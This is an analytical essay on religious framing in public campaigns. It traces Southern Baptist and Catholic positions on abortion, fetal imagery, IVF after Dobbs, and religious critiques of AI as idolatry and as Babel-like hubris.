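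Opponents of abortion reply that a mother has duties to her own child that nobody has to a stranger, and that in most pregnancies she willingly took part in the act that created the child. They add that disconnecting the violinist lets him die of his illness, whereas most abortions kill directly. Supporters of legal abortion answer that consent to sex is not consent to pregnancy. They also use the argument from caution against a ban, which they say imposes serious burdens on a woman whose personhood nobody doubts to protect a being whose personhood is only probable.

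John Paul II acknowledged that the decision to have an abortion is often tragic and painful, and that a woman may make it to protect her health or her other children. But he maintained that such reasons can never justify killing. The Religious Coalition for Abortion Rights, which included American Baptist and Jewish organisations, disagreed and worked to keep abortion legal, while recognising that its members differed over when it was morally justified.

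The four questions are as easy to answer for this counter-frame as for the frame it opposes. In this frame, legislators harm the woman by forcing her to continue a pregnancy, and they can stop by repealing the law. Campaigners can also point to identifiable victims. In 2012 Savita Halappanavar, a 31-year-old dentist, died of sepsis in an Irish hospital after staff refused her request to end a pregnancy that she was already miscarrying. Campaigners carried her photograph at marches, and in 2018 Irish voters repealed the constitutional clause that protected the unborn.

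### Southern Baptists from 1971 to 1984

The phrase "sanctity of human life" did not always come with a demand to ban abortion. In 1971, delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, declared in their *Resolution On Abortion* that the law should affirm "a high view of the sanctity of human life, including fetal life". In the same resolution they asked members to work for laws that would allow abortion after rape or incest, for severe fetal deformity, and where pregnancy was likely to damage the mother's emotional, mental or physical health. In 1974, the year after the Supreme Court made abortion a constitutional right in *Roe v. Wade*, delegates reaffirmed their position in the *Resolution On Abortion And Sanctity Of Human Life*, calling it a middle ground between abortion on demand and the view that all abortion is murder.

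In 1980 the Southern Baptist Convention passed a resolution with the same title as its 1971 one, asking for a law or constitutional amendment "prohibiting abortion except to save the life of the mother". Like the 1971 resolution, it affirmed the sanctity of life, but it added the factual claim that "all medical evidence" shows abortion ends the life of a developing human being, and it dropped the other exceptions. In 1982 the Convention went further and affirmed that life begins at conception and that the "pre-born" bear the image of God. Some Christians now apply the teaching about the image of God to AI.

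| Year | What delegates affirmed | What they wanted the law to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Sanctity of human life, including fetal life | Allow abortion for rape, incest, severe deformity or likely damage to the mother's health |
| 1976 | Sacredness of human life, including fetal life | Play only a limited role |
| 1980 | Sanctity of all human life, born and unborn | Prohibit abortion except to save the mother's life |
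| 1982 | Life begins at conception, and the "pre-born" bear the image of God | Prohibit abortion except to save the mother's physical life |

*The history of Southern Baptists shows they have not always opposed abortion*, an article in The Conversation by a scholar who was a Southern Baptist at the time, attributes the denomination's turn against abortion to a conservative wing that took control and to its leaders' beliefs about women, gender and sexuality. She cites a 1970 poll in which most Southern Baptist pastors supported abortion in several circumstances, and recalls that many evangelicals saw opposition to abortion as a "Catholic issue". The historian Daniel Williams describes the earlier views somewhat differently in *6 Questions with Daniel K. Williams* (2016), saying that only a small minority of conservative evangelicals were thoroughly pro-choice around 1970, though most accepted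 that abortion could be legitimate.

Part of the explanation is that the law had changed. In 1971 most states banned nearly all abortions, so the delegates were asking for looser laws. After *Roe* the law was far more permissive than the one they had requested, and a large part of the 1980 resolution is a complaint about "abortion on demand". This explains why the delegates wanted restrictions, but not why they dropped the exception for rape and incest, which required applying the principle more strictly than they had nine years earlier.

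### What pictures of the fetus added

John Paul II wrote that the unborn child is so defenceless that it lacks even the "poignant power of a newborn baby's cries and tears". Pictures partly made up for this. In 1965 *Life* magazine published Lennart Nilsson's colour photographs of human development, in which a fetus appears to float in space, though surgeons had removed most of the embryos and fetuses he photographed. In 1984 Bernard Nathanson, a doctor who had helped to found the abortion-rights group NARAL, narrated *The Silent Scream*, an ultrasound film of an abortion at twelve weeks. He told viewers they could see the child open its mouth to scream. Other doctors objected that a fetus of that age cannot feel pain and that the movement was a reflex.

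The pictures let audiences see the frame's victim without relying on Psalm 139. Nathanson was an atheist when he changed his mind, and he became a Catholic only years later. But the political scientist Rosalind Petchesky pointed out in 1987 that such images show the fetus as if it lived alone, with the woman's body reduced to a background or absent. Viewers of Nilsson's photographs therefore see the fetus, whom one side considers harmed, but not the woman, whom the other side considers harmed.

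It is harder to show that the pictures changed many minds. The Christian Century reported a 2009 Gallup poll of 1,015 American adults in which 51 per cent called themselves pro-life and 42 per cent pro-choice, compared with 44 and 50 per cent a year earlier. Wendy Wright, the president of Concerned Women for America, credited two decades of ultrasound images. But a gradual influence over twenty years does not explain a sudden one-year shift well, and Gallup itself suggested that people were reacting against President Obama's support for abortion rights.

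### One procedure

By the 1990s the movement could not get what the Southern Baptists had asked for in 1980, because the Supreme Court reaffirmed the right to abortion in 1992 and a constitutional amendment had no prospect of passing. In 1995 opponents of abortion in Congress introduced a bill against what they called "partial-birth abortion". Doctors call the method intact dilation and extraction. The doctor draws the body of the fetus out feet first and then collapses the skull so that the head can pass. Campaigners circulated line drawings of each step.

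The demand covered very few abortions, about 2,200 of some 1.3 million in 2000, as estimated by the Guttmacher Institute, a research body that supports abortion rights. But the procedure took place so close to birth that a person could object to it without believing that life begins at conception. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator who generally supported abortion rights, said it came close to infanticide. For a feet-first delivery, the bill applied once the body had emerged past the navel, close to the point at which the Mishnah forbids anyone to touch the child.

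President Clinton vetoed the bill in 1996 and again in 1997. At the first veto, he was joined by women who had undergone the operation after doctors found severe abnormalities in pregnancies they had wanted. President Bush signed a similar law in 2003, and the Supreme Court upheld it five to four in 2007. In her dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected that the law did not save a single fetus, because it banned one method and left doctors free to use another. Supporters could reply that it established the principle that a legislature may protect a fetus and made the public think about what an abortion involves. Both assessments may be right. The movement won a national law by narrowing its demand, but the law stopped almost none of the acts that the movement considered killing.

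### People who joined before they believed

Munson's *The Making of Pro-life Activists* found that many people joined the movement before they formed convictions about fetal life. Munson took the life histories of 82 activists in four parts of the United States and interviewed people with similar backgrounds who were not active. Shields's *The Accidental Activists* reports that only 13 per cent of Munson's activists, or about eleven people, had approached an organisation on their own initiative because of strong convictions. About half had been ambivalent or pro-choice before they took part. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Actions > Awareness* puts the shares at 23 per cent pro-choice and 20 per cent undecided at their first event.

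Most newcomers came because somebody they knew invited them. One woman attended a legislative hearing because her doctor urged her to. Others went with a roommate, a neighbour or a relative, sometimes with little idea of what the event was about. Almost all were at a turning point, such as a marriage, a move, a first child or retirement, and had time and were open to new commitments. People with firm anti-abortion views and a settled life rarely became active. The newcomers developed articulate beliefs after they began to take part. One in five found religious faith when they became active or later, so scripture cannot have been their original reason for taking part.

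The churches also didn't supply much organisation. Daniel Cere, who reviewed the book for the Catholic magazine Commonweal, reports that only one of the 53 members of the National Right to Life Committee was a minister, and that activists complained that their pastors almost never preached on abortion. Clergy thought the subject would divide their congregations.

Munson's study is the strongest evidence so far that personal ties and organisation can come before a frame. It also fills a gap in Ketelaars's survey, which could not show whether demonstrators already agreed with the organisers when they arrived. Munson's finding fits the interviews for the University of Notre Dame's *How Americans Understand Abortion* (2020), in which most participants had never discussed abortion in depth.

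Munson's study is limited by its reliance on activists' memories of their earlier opinions, since converts to any cause may exaggerate how much their views changed. More than half of the activists also already leaned against abortion when they first took part. Cere admires the book but thinks Munson underrates the first meeting, which Cere regards as an invitation to convert as well as a social occasion. And if newcomers learn their beliefs inside the movement, the movement must have beliefs to teach them, so a frame may matter more for keeping people than for attracting them.

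All the groups in the movement believed that an unborn child's life matters, but they acted on that belief in different ways. Munson sorted them into those that lobbied for laws, protested at clinics, educated the public or ran centres offering pregnant women money and support. The centres had by far the most volunteers, who argued mainly that abortion harms women. The groups rarely worked together and often disapproved of one another's methods.

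### Bernardin's wider ethic

The sanctity of life might cover many things besides abortion. Cassidy (2022), drawing on Williams's research, recounts that in the early 1970s many opponents of abortion tried to join the rights of the unborn to a liberal programme of antiwar activism and poverty relief. Joseph Bernardin, the archbishop of Chicago, proposed the most ambitious version in a lecture at Fordham University in December 1983. The American bishops had published their letter on nuclear weapons seven months earlier, and he had just become chairman of their committee on abortion. In the lecture, *A Consistent Ethic of Life*, Bernardin (1983) argued that abortion and nuclear weapons should be judged by one principle.

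The principle forbids directly intending to kill innocent people. It rules out abortion if the fetus is a human being, and bombing a city whatever the enemy has done first. Bernardin observed that some Americans accepted the principle for the fetus but thought the bishops had exceeded their authority on defence, while others took the opposite view. He argued that nobody could uphold it in one case while weakening it in the other.

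He then extended the ethic to quality of life, saying that those who defend the right to be born must also visibly defend the quality of life of the hungry, the homeless, undocumented immigrants and the unemployed. That meant taking positions on taxes, welfare, nutrition and health care.

When Bernardin extended the frame from abortion to attacks on cities, the victim changed but the act was still killing, and the demand stayed precise. An officer ordered to attack a civilian centre should refuse. When he extended it to welfare, there was no longer an act of killing or anyone who committed it. Nobody could check who had complied, because two legislators can both care about hungry children and vote differently on a nutrition bill. Bernardin knew the issues were distinct and said no single answer would solve them. He was proposing a general attitude of respect for life, which is closer to stewardship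 than to a prohibition.

The American bishops adopted the theme in 1985, as Bernardin noted in Priests for Life's *Address at Seattle University*. But within three years, Millies (2023) writes, Bernardin was lamenting that it had become controversial among right-to-life activists. Many feared that it let politicians who supported legal abortion claim a good record on everything else. The legal scholar Cathleen Kaveny wrote in Commonweal in 2013 that to say it had not caught on with the American hierarchy would be an understatement. Cardinal Blase Cupich, a later archbishop of Chicago, was still defending it at Fordham in 2023, according to the National Catholic Reporter (2023), and recast it as an "integral ethic of solidarity".

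This record fits the view that widening a frame weakens it, but does not prove it. The two American parties were dividing over abortion in the same years, and the ethic offended both by asking Republicans to support welfare and Democrats to oppose abortion. It would have struggled in any wording. The Los Angeles Times' *Excerpts From Pope's Encyclical* shows that John Paul II also counted poverty, hunger and the arms trade as violence against life, yet his condemnation of abortion lost none of its force among activists. He gave abortion a solemn judgment of its own, which kept it from becoming one issue among many.

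### Who commits the act

The frame specifies the act, abortion, but is less clear about who is to blame. *Evangelium Vitae* assigns responsibility to the mother, the father who pressures or abandons her, relatives, doctors and nurses, legislators, hospital administrators and international organisations that campaign for legalisation. Most anti-abortion organisations blame the doctor and the clinic and describe the woman as a second victim. In 2022 dozens of them signed an open letter opposing criminal penalties for women.

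A minority who call themselves abolitionists consider this inconsistent. They argue that if abortion is murder, the law should treat everyone who knowingly takes part as it treats other murderers, and no legislature should settle for partial measures. Like the founders of Jubilee 2000, they borrow the name and reasoning of the campaigners who demanded an immediate end to slavery. In 2021 they persuaded the Southern Baptist Convention to demand abolition "without exception or compromise". Faithwire's *Southern Baptist Convention Calls for Immediate Abolition of Abortion Without Exception* (2021) quotes Tom Ascol, one of their leaders, calling on the denomination to repent of its complicity, which the article traces to the resolutions of 1971 and 1974. A year later the convention passed another resolution that, according to ChurchLeaders' *SBC Apologizes to Sexual Abuse Survivors, Reaffirms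 Pro-Life Beliefs*, did not mention punishing women. The committee responsible said it wanted to reflect what most Southern Baptists thought.

In June 2022 the Supreme Court overturned *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and more than a dozen states then banned almost all abortions. The bans met much of the demand of 1980 in those states, but not the campaign's deeper demand for an end to abortion. The Guttmacher Institute counted more than a million abortions in the United States in 2023, about a tenth more than in 2020, as women travelled to other states or obtained pills by post. A change in the law is easy to check, but a campaign that objects to the killing itself also has to count deaths.

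### Frozen embryos

*Dobbs* also forced the movement to say whether its argument applied to in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and usually discard or freeze the embryos they do not transfer. Under John Paul II's second premise, each of these embryos is a human being. He had already extended the same rule to condemn research that destroyed such embryos.

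The test came in Alabama, where a hospital patient in Mobile wandered into a storage room in 2020, picked up several frozen embryos and dropped them. The couples whose embryos were destroyed sued, and in February 2024 the state's Supreme Court ruled that embryos outside the womb were children under a law on the wrongful death of minors. Chief Justice Tom Parker wrote a concurring opinion that relied on Genesis and the image of God. Several clinics stopped IVF treatments because they feared lawsuits.

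The ruling followed closely from its premise, but many politicians who accepted that premise rejected the result. Alabama's legislators had voted in 2019 to ban nearly all abortions, but less than three weeks after the ruling they passed a law protecting IVF clinics. Donald Trump, whose appointments to the Supreme Court had made *Dobbs* possible, declared his support for IVF. In June 2024 Southern Baptist delegates urged couples to use only methods that respect every embryo and asked governments to restrict the others, but did not call for a ban on IVF. In a Gallup poll that spring, about eight in ten Americans called IVF morally acceptable, but they were almost evenly divided over destroying embryos.

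Bernardin had widened the frame by loosening its principle, but the Alabama judges kept the principle strict and applied it to an embryo of a few cells, which has no face to show on an ultrasound. The adults involved were couples trying to have children, and few in the movement wanted to accuse them. Supporters of IVF could show photographs of children born through it.

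## Idolatry: the charge of worshipping what we make

Idolatry is first of all a wrong done to God, whereas opponents of abortion and slavery condemn them as wrongs done to human beings. In Exodus 20:5 God forbids idolatry because he is "a jealous God". The charge is awkward in public debate because a listener who does not believe in God will not see that anyone has been wronged. Christian and Jewish writers have nevertheless brought it against people's use of AI, partly because AI seems to resemble the biblical idols, which were man-made things with mouths and eyes.

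### What the texts forbid

In Exodus 20:3-5 God forbids Israel to have other gods, to make carved images, and to bow down to them or serve them. The best-known breach comes twelve chapters later. While Moses is away on Mount Sinai, the people grow impatient and ask his brother Aaron for a god to lead them. He casts a calf from their gold earrings but proclaims a feast to the Lord, the God who had brought them out of Egypt, so it is unclear whether the people had changed gods. *History of the Divine Service*, a lecture from the Israeli seminary Yeshivat Har Etzion, finds that the verses seem to treat the calf as idolatry but asks whether another description is possible. According to The Jewish Chronicle's *Ki Tissa*, the medieval philosopher Judah Halevi thought the Israelites sincerely wanted to be near God but chose a forbidden means.

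The philosophers Moshe Halbertal and Avishai Margalit drew a general distinction from such cases in their book *Idolatry* (1992). As The New York Review of Books explains it, a person can commit idolatry by worshipping the wrong god or by worshipping in the wrong way, which the rabbis called "strange" worship. On Halevi's reading, worshipping the calf was strange worship.

Other biblical writers ridicule idols. Isaiah 44 follows a carpenter who cuts down a tree, burns half of it to roast his meat, carves the rest into a god and prays to it to save him. Psalm 115 describes idols with mouths that cannot speak and eyes that cannot see, then warns that those who make or trust in idols will become like them.

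The nearest Islamic concept is *shirk*, which means associating something with God as a partner. A person commits *shirk* by treating any created thing, not only a statue, as sharing in God's powers. The Quran warns (4:48) that God does not forgive this in someone who dies without repenting. Like Isaiah, the Quran also describes other gods as helpless. In one parable (22:73-74), the beings people call on besides God could not together create a fly, or recover what a fly had stolen.

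### The argument against AI

Set out step by step, the charge runs as follows:

1. People make AI.
2. They credit it with powers it does not have.
3. They trust or serve it as they should trust or serve only God.
4. They come to resemble it.

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued with Pope Francis's approval, stresses in paragraph 105 that people design AI systems, train them on human material and keep them running. Paragraph 106 adds a verse from the Book of Wisdom, which says that what a mortal makes is dead and that he is better than the objects he worships.

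The claim about false powers was easy to defend when idols were wooden. AI systems can do some of what their admirers claim, such as answering questions and writing computer programs. The Vatican acknowledges this difficulty in paragraph 105, where it warns that AI may be more seductive than the idols of Psalm 115 because it can "speak", or at least seem to. One reply is that the speech is borrowed, and an article in UnHerd, written soon after the release of the language model GPT-4 in 2023, described such systems as idols that talk only in "the ventriloquised voice of human beings". Chancey gives a better reply in *AI Is Impressive. But It's Not Transcendent*, an article for the evangelical Gospel Coalition. He argues that Isaiah's idol would still be an idol if it could talk, see and reason, because it would still be a created thing receiving what belongs to the Creator.

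Chancey's answer protects the charge of idolatry against any future advance in AI, but it makes the charge depend entirely on there being a God who alone deserves worship. Isaiah could refute an idol by pointing out that its maker had burned the other half of the wood to cook his food, and anyone could follow that argument, whatever god they believed in. That argument is not enough if the idol really can do impressive things.

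Worship is also harder to recognise here than in the workshop Isaiah describes, since hardly anyone kneels to a computer. Chancey defines idolatry as looking to something else for what only God can provide, above all meaning and salvation. Paragraph 104 of the Vatican's note similarly concerns people who turn to AI for fulfilment. People may come to do this gradually. The twelfth-century philosopher Maimonides thought idolatry began with people who honoured the stars as God's servants, and whose descendants forgot God. Rabbi Abraham, in *On Idolatry as Split Consciousness, and on Sins in General*, finds this account incomplete because it does not explain how anyone comes to believe a log has power. Abraham's own explanation is that people first want to do something, then build a false theory to justify it, and eventually live by that theory.

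The Vatican also argues in paragraph 105 that when people treat AI as a greater "Other", humanity is worshipping itself rather than the machine, and becomes enslaved to its own work.

The last step, resemblance, depends least on belief in God. It is central to *Idols of the Valley*, a review in The New Atlantis of *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical on AI that Pope Leo XIV published in May 2026. The reviewer, the Jewish political writer Yuval Levin, was frustrated that Leo refers to an "idolatry of profit" but says little else about idols. Levin thinks idols have always appealed to people as shortcuts. The God of the Bible asks for a way of life that slowly forms a person's character, while an idol promises the benefits without the work. AI can likewise give a student the essay without the effort of thinking it through. Levin understands the psalm to warn that people who take enough of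 these shortcuts become tools themselves. In *The Pope Found Babel in AI. Here's What Rabbis Saw*, Polonetsky and Tene (2026) warn that people may get into the habit of regarding speech as output and other people as data, even if the idol never comes alive.

In this version of the charge, the victim is a person whose judgment withers, so a teacher with no religion could accept it. The fear is reasonable, but its support is a psalm, and neither essay offers evidence that heavy users of AI change in this way.

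In The Christian Century's *The price of AI's techno-religious promises*, Colton Bernasol describes workers and the environment as sacrifices that AI's promoters ask society to make. The image of sacrifice lets a preacher shift attention from the worshippers to the people their worship harms. Bernasol is concerned with present harms, though, rather than a future catastrophe.

### Builders who speak of a god

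Some people have held the kind of religion that the charge of idolatry attacks. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future. Its 2015 filing, quoted by the University of Chicago Divinity School, committed it to "the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". The wording leaves open whether members would build this Godhead or discover one that already existed. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* recounts that Levandowski closed the church in 2021, gave its remaining funds of more than $172,000 to a civil-rights charity, and announced its revival in November 2023 with "a couple thousand people".

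He said then that engineers were creating things that could "see everything, be everywhere, know everything". Muslims, Jews and Christians reserve these attributes for God, so the statement is close to a textbook case of *shirk*. He also promised that people would be able to talk to God "literally" and know that it was listening. Christianity Today offered the quotation to preachers, commenting that people have always wanted a visible god they can control, as the Israelites did at Sinai.

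It is harder to show that the wider industry shares this faith. Chancey reports hearing researchers at conferences describe their work with religious fervour, as the thing that will save humanity or destroy it. He also criticises a machine-learning paper, "A Taxonomy of Transcendence", but the paper uses "transcendence" for a model outperforming each of the people it learned from, and he concedes that the borrowing was mostly accidental. A. G. Elrod, a Christian who researches AI, is more careful, and in Preaching Today he confines the charge to "the open idolatry of some AGI boosters". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that could match people at most kinds of thinking.

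Some preachers blame the machine instead. Mint's *AI has a god problem* describes a sermon on the Book of Revelation by Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in Orangeburg, South Carolina, who told his congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God". He has preached for some fifty years and hears more anxiety about AI than about wars or the economy. His claim isn't really a charge of idolatry, since in Isaiah the log has no aims and the fault lies entirely with the carpenter who worships it. A machine that wants to be God is a rival with aims of its own, which is much closer to what people who warn of AI risk have in mind.

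James McGrath, a New Testament scholar at Butler University, rejects that picture. In Patheos' *Religion And Rogue AI* (2026), he writes that his big concern is humans who "treat the work of their hands as divine", not a sentient AI that rebels. A week later, in Patheos' *Agentic AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he again wrote that the threat comes from the humans "holding the keys" rather than from anything like Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. McGrath's view is the traditional one. On this view, idolatry is an alternative to the fear of losing control of AI, not a religious expression of that fear.

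### Three cases

**Praying with a chatbot.** *Texas Pastor Warns of Idolatry Amid Increase Usage of Idolatry Among Christians* (Quintanilla, 2025) reports one pastor's warning about believers who seek spiritual guidance from AI. Some use an app called Text With Jesus, which runs on OpenAI's ChatGPT. Under Halbertal and Margalit's distinction, someone who regards the program itself as divine is worshipping the wrong god, while someone who believes that Christ is answering through the app is worshipping the right god by a strange method. A person who asks for help with the wording and then prays is probably doing neither, like someone who reads from a printed prayer book.

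The user is the main offender, though the company that makes a program speak as Jesus shares the blame. Both could stop. A pastor can ask a congregation to delete the app, and the developer can withdraw it or have it present itself as a program. This is the clearest case of idolatry among the three and the one least related to catastrophe.

**Obeying an automated verdict.** Suppose a program marks a woman as a probable benefit cheat, and an official stops her payments without opening her file. The woman is the victim, but if anyone is an idolater it is the official, who has treated the program's verdict as beyond question. A well-known Islamic tradition supports calling such obedience worship. When Adi ibn Hatim, a convert from Christianity, objected that Christians had never worshipped their monks, Muhammad replied that they had obeyed the monks who forbade what God allowed, and that this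 was worship.

Still, it is not a sin to defer to a thermometer or an actuarial table. In paragraph 94, the Vatican urges caution about handing decisions on people to algorithms, and in paragraph 111 it quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev on the unworthiness of transferring responsibility to a machine. It does not call either practice idolatry. Its concern leads easily to a rule that a named official must review each case and answer for the result, and an inspector could check whether an office followed it. The woman's lawyer would not need the charge of idolatry, though it would help explain why officials defer to the program.

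**Training a superintelligence.** A superintelligence would be an AI that greatly outperformed all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. On Chancey's definition, an engineer who expects such a system to abolish death and govern humanity wisely is an idolater, because he hopes to receive salvation from it. A colleague may do the same work for the salary, or for fear that a rival company will build one first, and would cause the same catastrophe. If greed counts as idolatry, as it does in Colossians 3:5, the charge also covers working for the salary, but then it applies equally to any lucrative trade.

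Chancey wants people to give up their misplaced hope in AI, but he does not ask anyone to stop training the systems. He wants more Christians in the laboratories and boardrooms, rejects hostility to technology, and recommends using AI as a tool. The Vatican takes a similar position. In paragraph 101 it accepts that the "existential risk" some researchers fear demands serious attention, but it goes on to call malicious use the more pressing concern. It discusses both under warfare, three paragraphs before it turns to worship.

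### Objections and replies

The story of the golden calf suggests that worshippers bear more of the blame than builders. In Sefaria's translation, it ends with God sending a plague on the people "for what they did with the calf that Aaron made". Aaron survives and becomes high priest. Applied to AI, this reading would put more of the blame on customers than on companies.

Several passages of scripture, however, condemn making idols as well as worshipping them. Exodus 20:4 forbids making an image as well as bowing to it, Deuteronomy 27:15 curses the craftsman, and Psalm 115 mentions makers before those who trust in idols. Maimonides held that a Jew who makes an idol for someone else has broken the law even if he never worships it. Chancey adds the silversmiths of Ephesus in Acts 19, who rioted because Paul's preaching threatened their sales of temple goods, and compares them with companies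 whose profits and quasi-religious convictions support each other. But in all these texts the craftsman makes an object for worship. A carpenter who sells a table has not sinned if the buyer prays to it. The argument therefore applies to Levandowski, and to firms that market a companion or an oracle, but not to a company that sells office software and never mentions salvation.

The charge applies equally to a safe AI. People would have more reason to adore a system that never harmed anyone, always obeyed and cured most diseases than to adore a dangerous one. The underlying question, raised in an endorsement of a book by the rabbi Alon Goshen Gottstein, is whether idolatry is forbidden because it displaces God or because it is a source of great evil. If it is forbidden because it displaces God, making AI safe does nothing about the sin and might make it more tempting.

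Believers who accept this can say that safety was never their only concern, and Levin's worry about shortcuts applies even to a harmless machine. Another book review, Apple's *God Versus Gods* (2019), points to the second answer by describing biblical idolatry as a false morality as well as a false theology. On that view, the worship itself does damage. People who think a system is all-knowing will be slow to notice its mistakes and reluctant to switch it off, and a builder who believes he is creating a saviour may accept risks that he would refuse for an ordinary product. This is the best argument for connecting idolatry with AI risk. But if idolatry matters because it causes carelessness, a campaign could attack the carelessness directly.

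A third difficulty is that people may fear an AI without revering it. Pearls and Irritations' *Trembling before the religion of AI* cites surveys in which most respondents are more anxious than excited about AI. These people will not recognise themselves in a sermon about worship, which weakens the frame. An AI system could also escape control even if everyone distrusted it.

In the Bible, "fear" often means worship, which gives preachers a reply. 2 Kings 17:35, for example, commands Israel not to fear other gods. SermonAudio's *AI in the Beginning* accordingly counts AI as a vehicle for idolatry when people fear it more than they fear God's sovereignty. But this makes idolaters of the people who warn about AI. Chancey comes close to saying so when he describes discussion of AI safety as the apocalyptic branch of a new religion. Woodward (2026), in *Building God, Fearing Doom*, likewise introduces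 hopes of overcoming death and fears of the end of civilisation as parts of one "theology" in Silicon Valley. The same texts thus support a counter-frame in which people should trust God and stop being afraid of a machine. In the climate experiment, an article about God's control of the earth's future reduced Americans' concern, and a sermon of this kind could well do the same for AI.

### Nuclear weapons as idols

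Opponents of nuclear weapons had already accused people of worshipping a dangerous technology. The biblical basis for the charge is in Isaiah 2, the same chapter that speaks of beating swords into ploughshares. In verses 7-8 the prophet complains that the land is full of chariots and idols, and that the people bow down to the work of their hands. *Indefensible Weapons* (1982), by the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton and the lawyer Richard Falk, gave the idea a secular form, "nuclearism", meaning dependence on the bomb for security and even a kind of salvation.

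In their 1986 letter *In Defense of Creation*, the bishops of the United Methodist Church called nuclear deterrence an idol of national security and refused it the provisional acceptance that the American Catholic bishops had given three years earlier. They also asked for a comprehensive test ban, phased reductions, a ban on weapons in space and an agreement not to use nuclear weapons first.

So the charge of idolatry has appeared beside precise demands, but it didn't produce them. Arms-control specialists had devised the measures, and the Catholic bishops had supported several of them by just-war reasoning. A citizen could agree that deterrence had become an idol and conclude only that Americans should trust it less. The charge did give a church a reason to withhold its blessing, which it can do by itself. Similarly, when the Vatican's note repeats Francis's call, in paragraph 100, to prohibit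 the use of weapons that choose their own targets, it argues from the machine's lack of moral judgment, not from idolatry.

The nuclear case helps show how a charge of idolatry can apply to something people fear. Few people loved the missiles, but governments trusted their own weapons while fearing their enemies', and the Methodist bishops directed the charge at that trust. A government that fears a rival's superintelligence and relies on building one first would be open to the same charge.

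Rulers have sometimes acted on a charge of idolatry alone. King Hezekiah broke up a bronze serpent because Israelites were burning incense to it, although Moses had made it (2 Kings 18:4). In 1524 the city council of Zurich, influenced by the reformer Huldrych Zwingli, ordered images out of the churches. In each case it was clear who had to act, and anyone who entered the building could see whether he had. The reformers believed that the objects by then had no use except devotion, so removing them lost nothing of value.

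The Mishnah records a harder case, in which some Romans asked the Jewish elders why God did not destroy the idols if he disliked them. The elders answered that he would if people worshipped only things the world did not need, but they also worship the sun and the moon, and he would not ruin the world because of fools. Supporters of AI can likewise argue that a technology hospitals use should not be destroyed just because some people worship it. A campaign to stop companies from training a superintelligence would have to show that the world can do without one or that it is too dangerous to build, and the charge of idolatry does not help to show either.

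## Babel, hubris and the golem: warnings to builders

Isaiah mocks the carpenter for praying to his log but doesn't object to him cutting down the tree. In the story of the Tower of Babel, God intervenes during construction, before anyone has used the tower. The story is therefore a more natural warning to AI companies than the golden calf, and Pope Leo XIV opened *Magnifica Humanitas* with it.

### Nine verses without a verdict

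In Genesis 11:1–9, everyone on earth speaks one language. They settle on a plain in Shinar, in Mesopotamia, and use baked brick instead of stone. They propose to build a city and a tower "with its top in the heavens" (Biblia, *Genesis 11:1–9*) and to make a name for themselves, so that they will not be scattered over the earth. God comes down to look and says that nothing they propose will now be impossible for them, so he confuses their speech and scatters them, and they stop building. The narrator derives the city's name, Babel (Babylon), from a Hebrew verb for "confuse".

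God never tells the builders of Babel what they have done wrong. The rabbis of the Talmud noticed this because the Mishnah had denied that generation a share in the world to come. According to Sefaria's *Tower of Babel*, one school taught that the builders meant to climb to heaven and strike it with axes until its waters flowed out. Scholars in the land of Israel laughed at this and asked why the builders would then have chosen a valley instead of a mountain.

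### Pride, uniformity and the fallen brick

Most readers have concluded that the builders were proud. The Book of Jubilees, a Jewish retelling of Genesis from about the second century BC, has them trying to reach heaven, and Milton and Bruegel made the tower famous as a work of pride. Rabbis added details to the story in midrash, their commentary on scripture. In one version, quoted in Sefaria's *The Tower of Babel* (2017), one party of builders wants to live in heaven, another to fight God and a third to worship idols there. In another, described in Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Tower of Bavel*, the builders plan to put an idol holding a sword on top of the tower.

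The Babel story in Genesis has less to do with hubris than one would expect from its fame. The medieval commentator Rashbam, quoted in Sefaria's *Open Up*, pointed out that Deuteronomy 1:28 gives ordinary Canaanite cities walls that reach to heaven, so a tower that reaches to heaven is just a very tall one. Middleton (2012), in *The Deceptive Simplicity of Babel*, finds no charge of hubris or idolatry in the story. Many scholars identify the tower as a ziggurat, a stepped Mesopotamian temple tower. The Old Testament scholar John Walton persuaded Middleton that ziggurats were built for gods to come down, not for people to climb up and storm heaven, as older commentators assumed. On that view, the builders wanted divine approval for their city. Walton argues in *Christianity Today* that wanting a name and wanting to stay together are normal human wishes.

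Campaigners can still use Babel as a warning against pride, because a frame draws on the story its audience already knows. But pride is a motive, so a chief executive can sincerely deny it and nobody can check.

A second group of readers blames the builders' uniformity. Rashbam thought God scattered the builders because he had told human beings to fill the earth and they had chosen to stay in one place. Naftali Zvi Yehuda Berlin, a nineteenth-century rabbi known as the Netziv, argued that God was troubled because everyone thought the same thing, whatever it was. The Netziv took the tower for a lookout post from which the builders could see anyone trying to leave. According to HaTanakh, he reasoned that closed societies with no tolerance for others end in bloodshed, so God forced diversity on them. Nataf (2023), in *How Self-Love Becomes Totalitarianism*, reads this as a warning about modern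 dictatorship. Theodore Hiebert, a Christian scholar quoted by The Christian Century, denies that God was punishing anyone and treats cultural diversity as God's plan for the world. Strong (2008), in *Shattering the image of God*, disputes this interpretation.

The uniformity reading would have made sense to people who had lived under the Babylonian empire, and according to Bible Odyssey, the story is probably a late addition from after the exile in Babylon. But at least one rabbi saw good in the builders' unity. In one midrash, God destroyed the generation of the flood because its people robbed one another, but let the builders of Babel survive because they loved each other.

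Applied to AI, this second reading is about the concentration of power. Polonetsky and Tene say that two governments, half a dozen companies and a few individuals hold most of the world's computing power, capital and talent for advanced AI. They are also wary of a single global framework for AI, and think that the differences between countries' rules may be humanity's last safeguard. This conclusion is awkward for anyone worried about AI risk, because if the fault is too few builders, the remedy is more of them, and each additional developer could be the one that loses control of its AI. Stopping all of them at once would require governments to agree on a single text.

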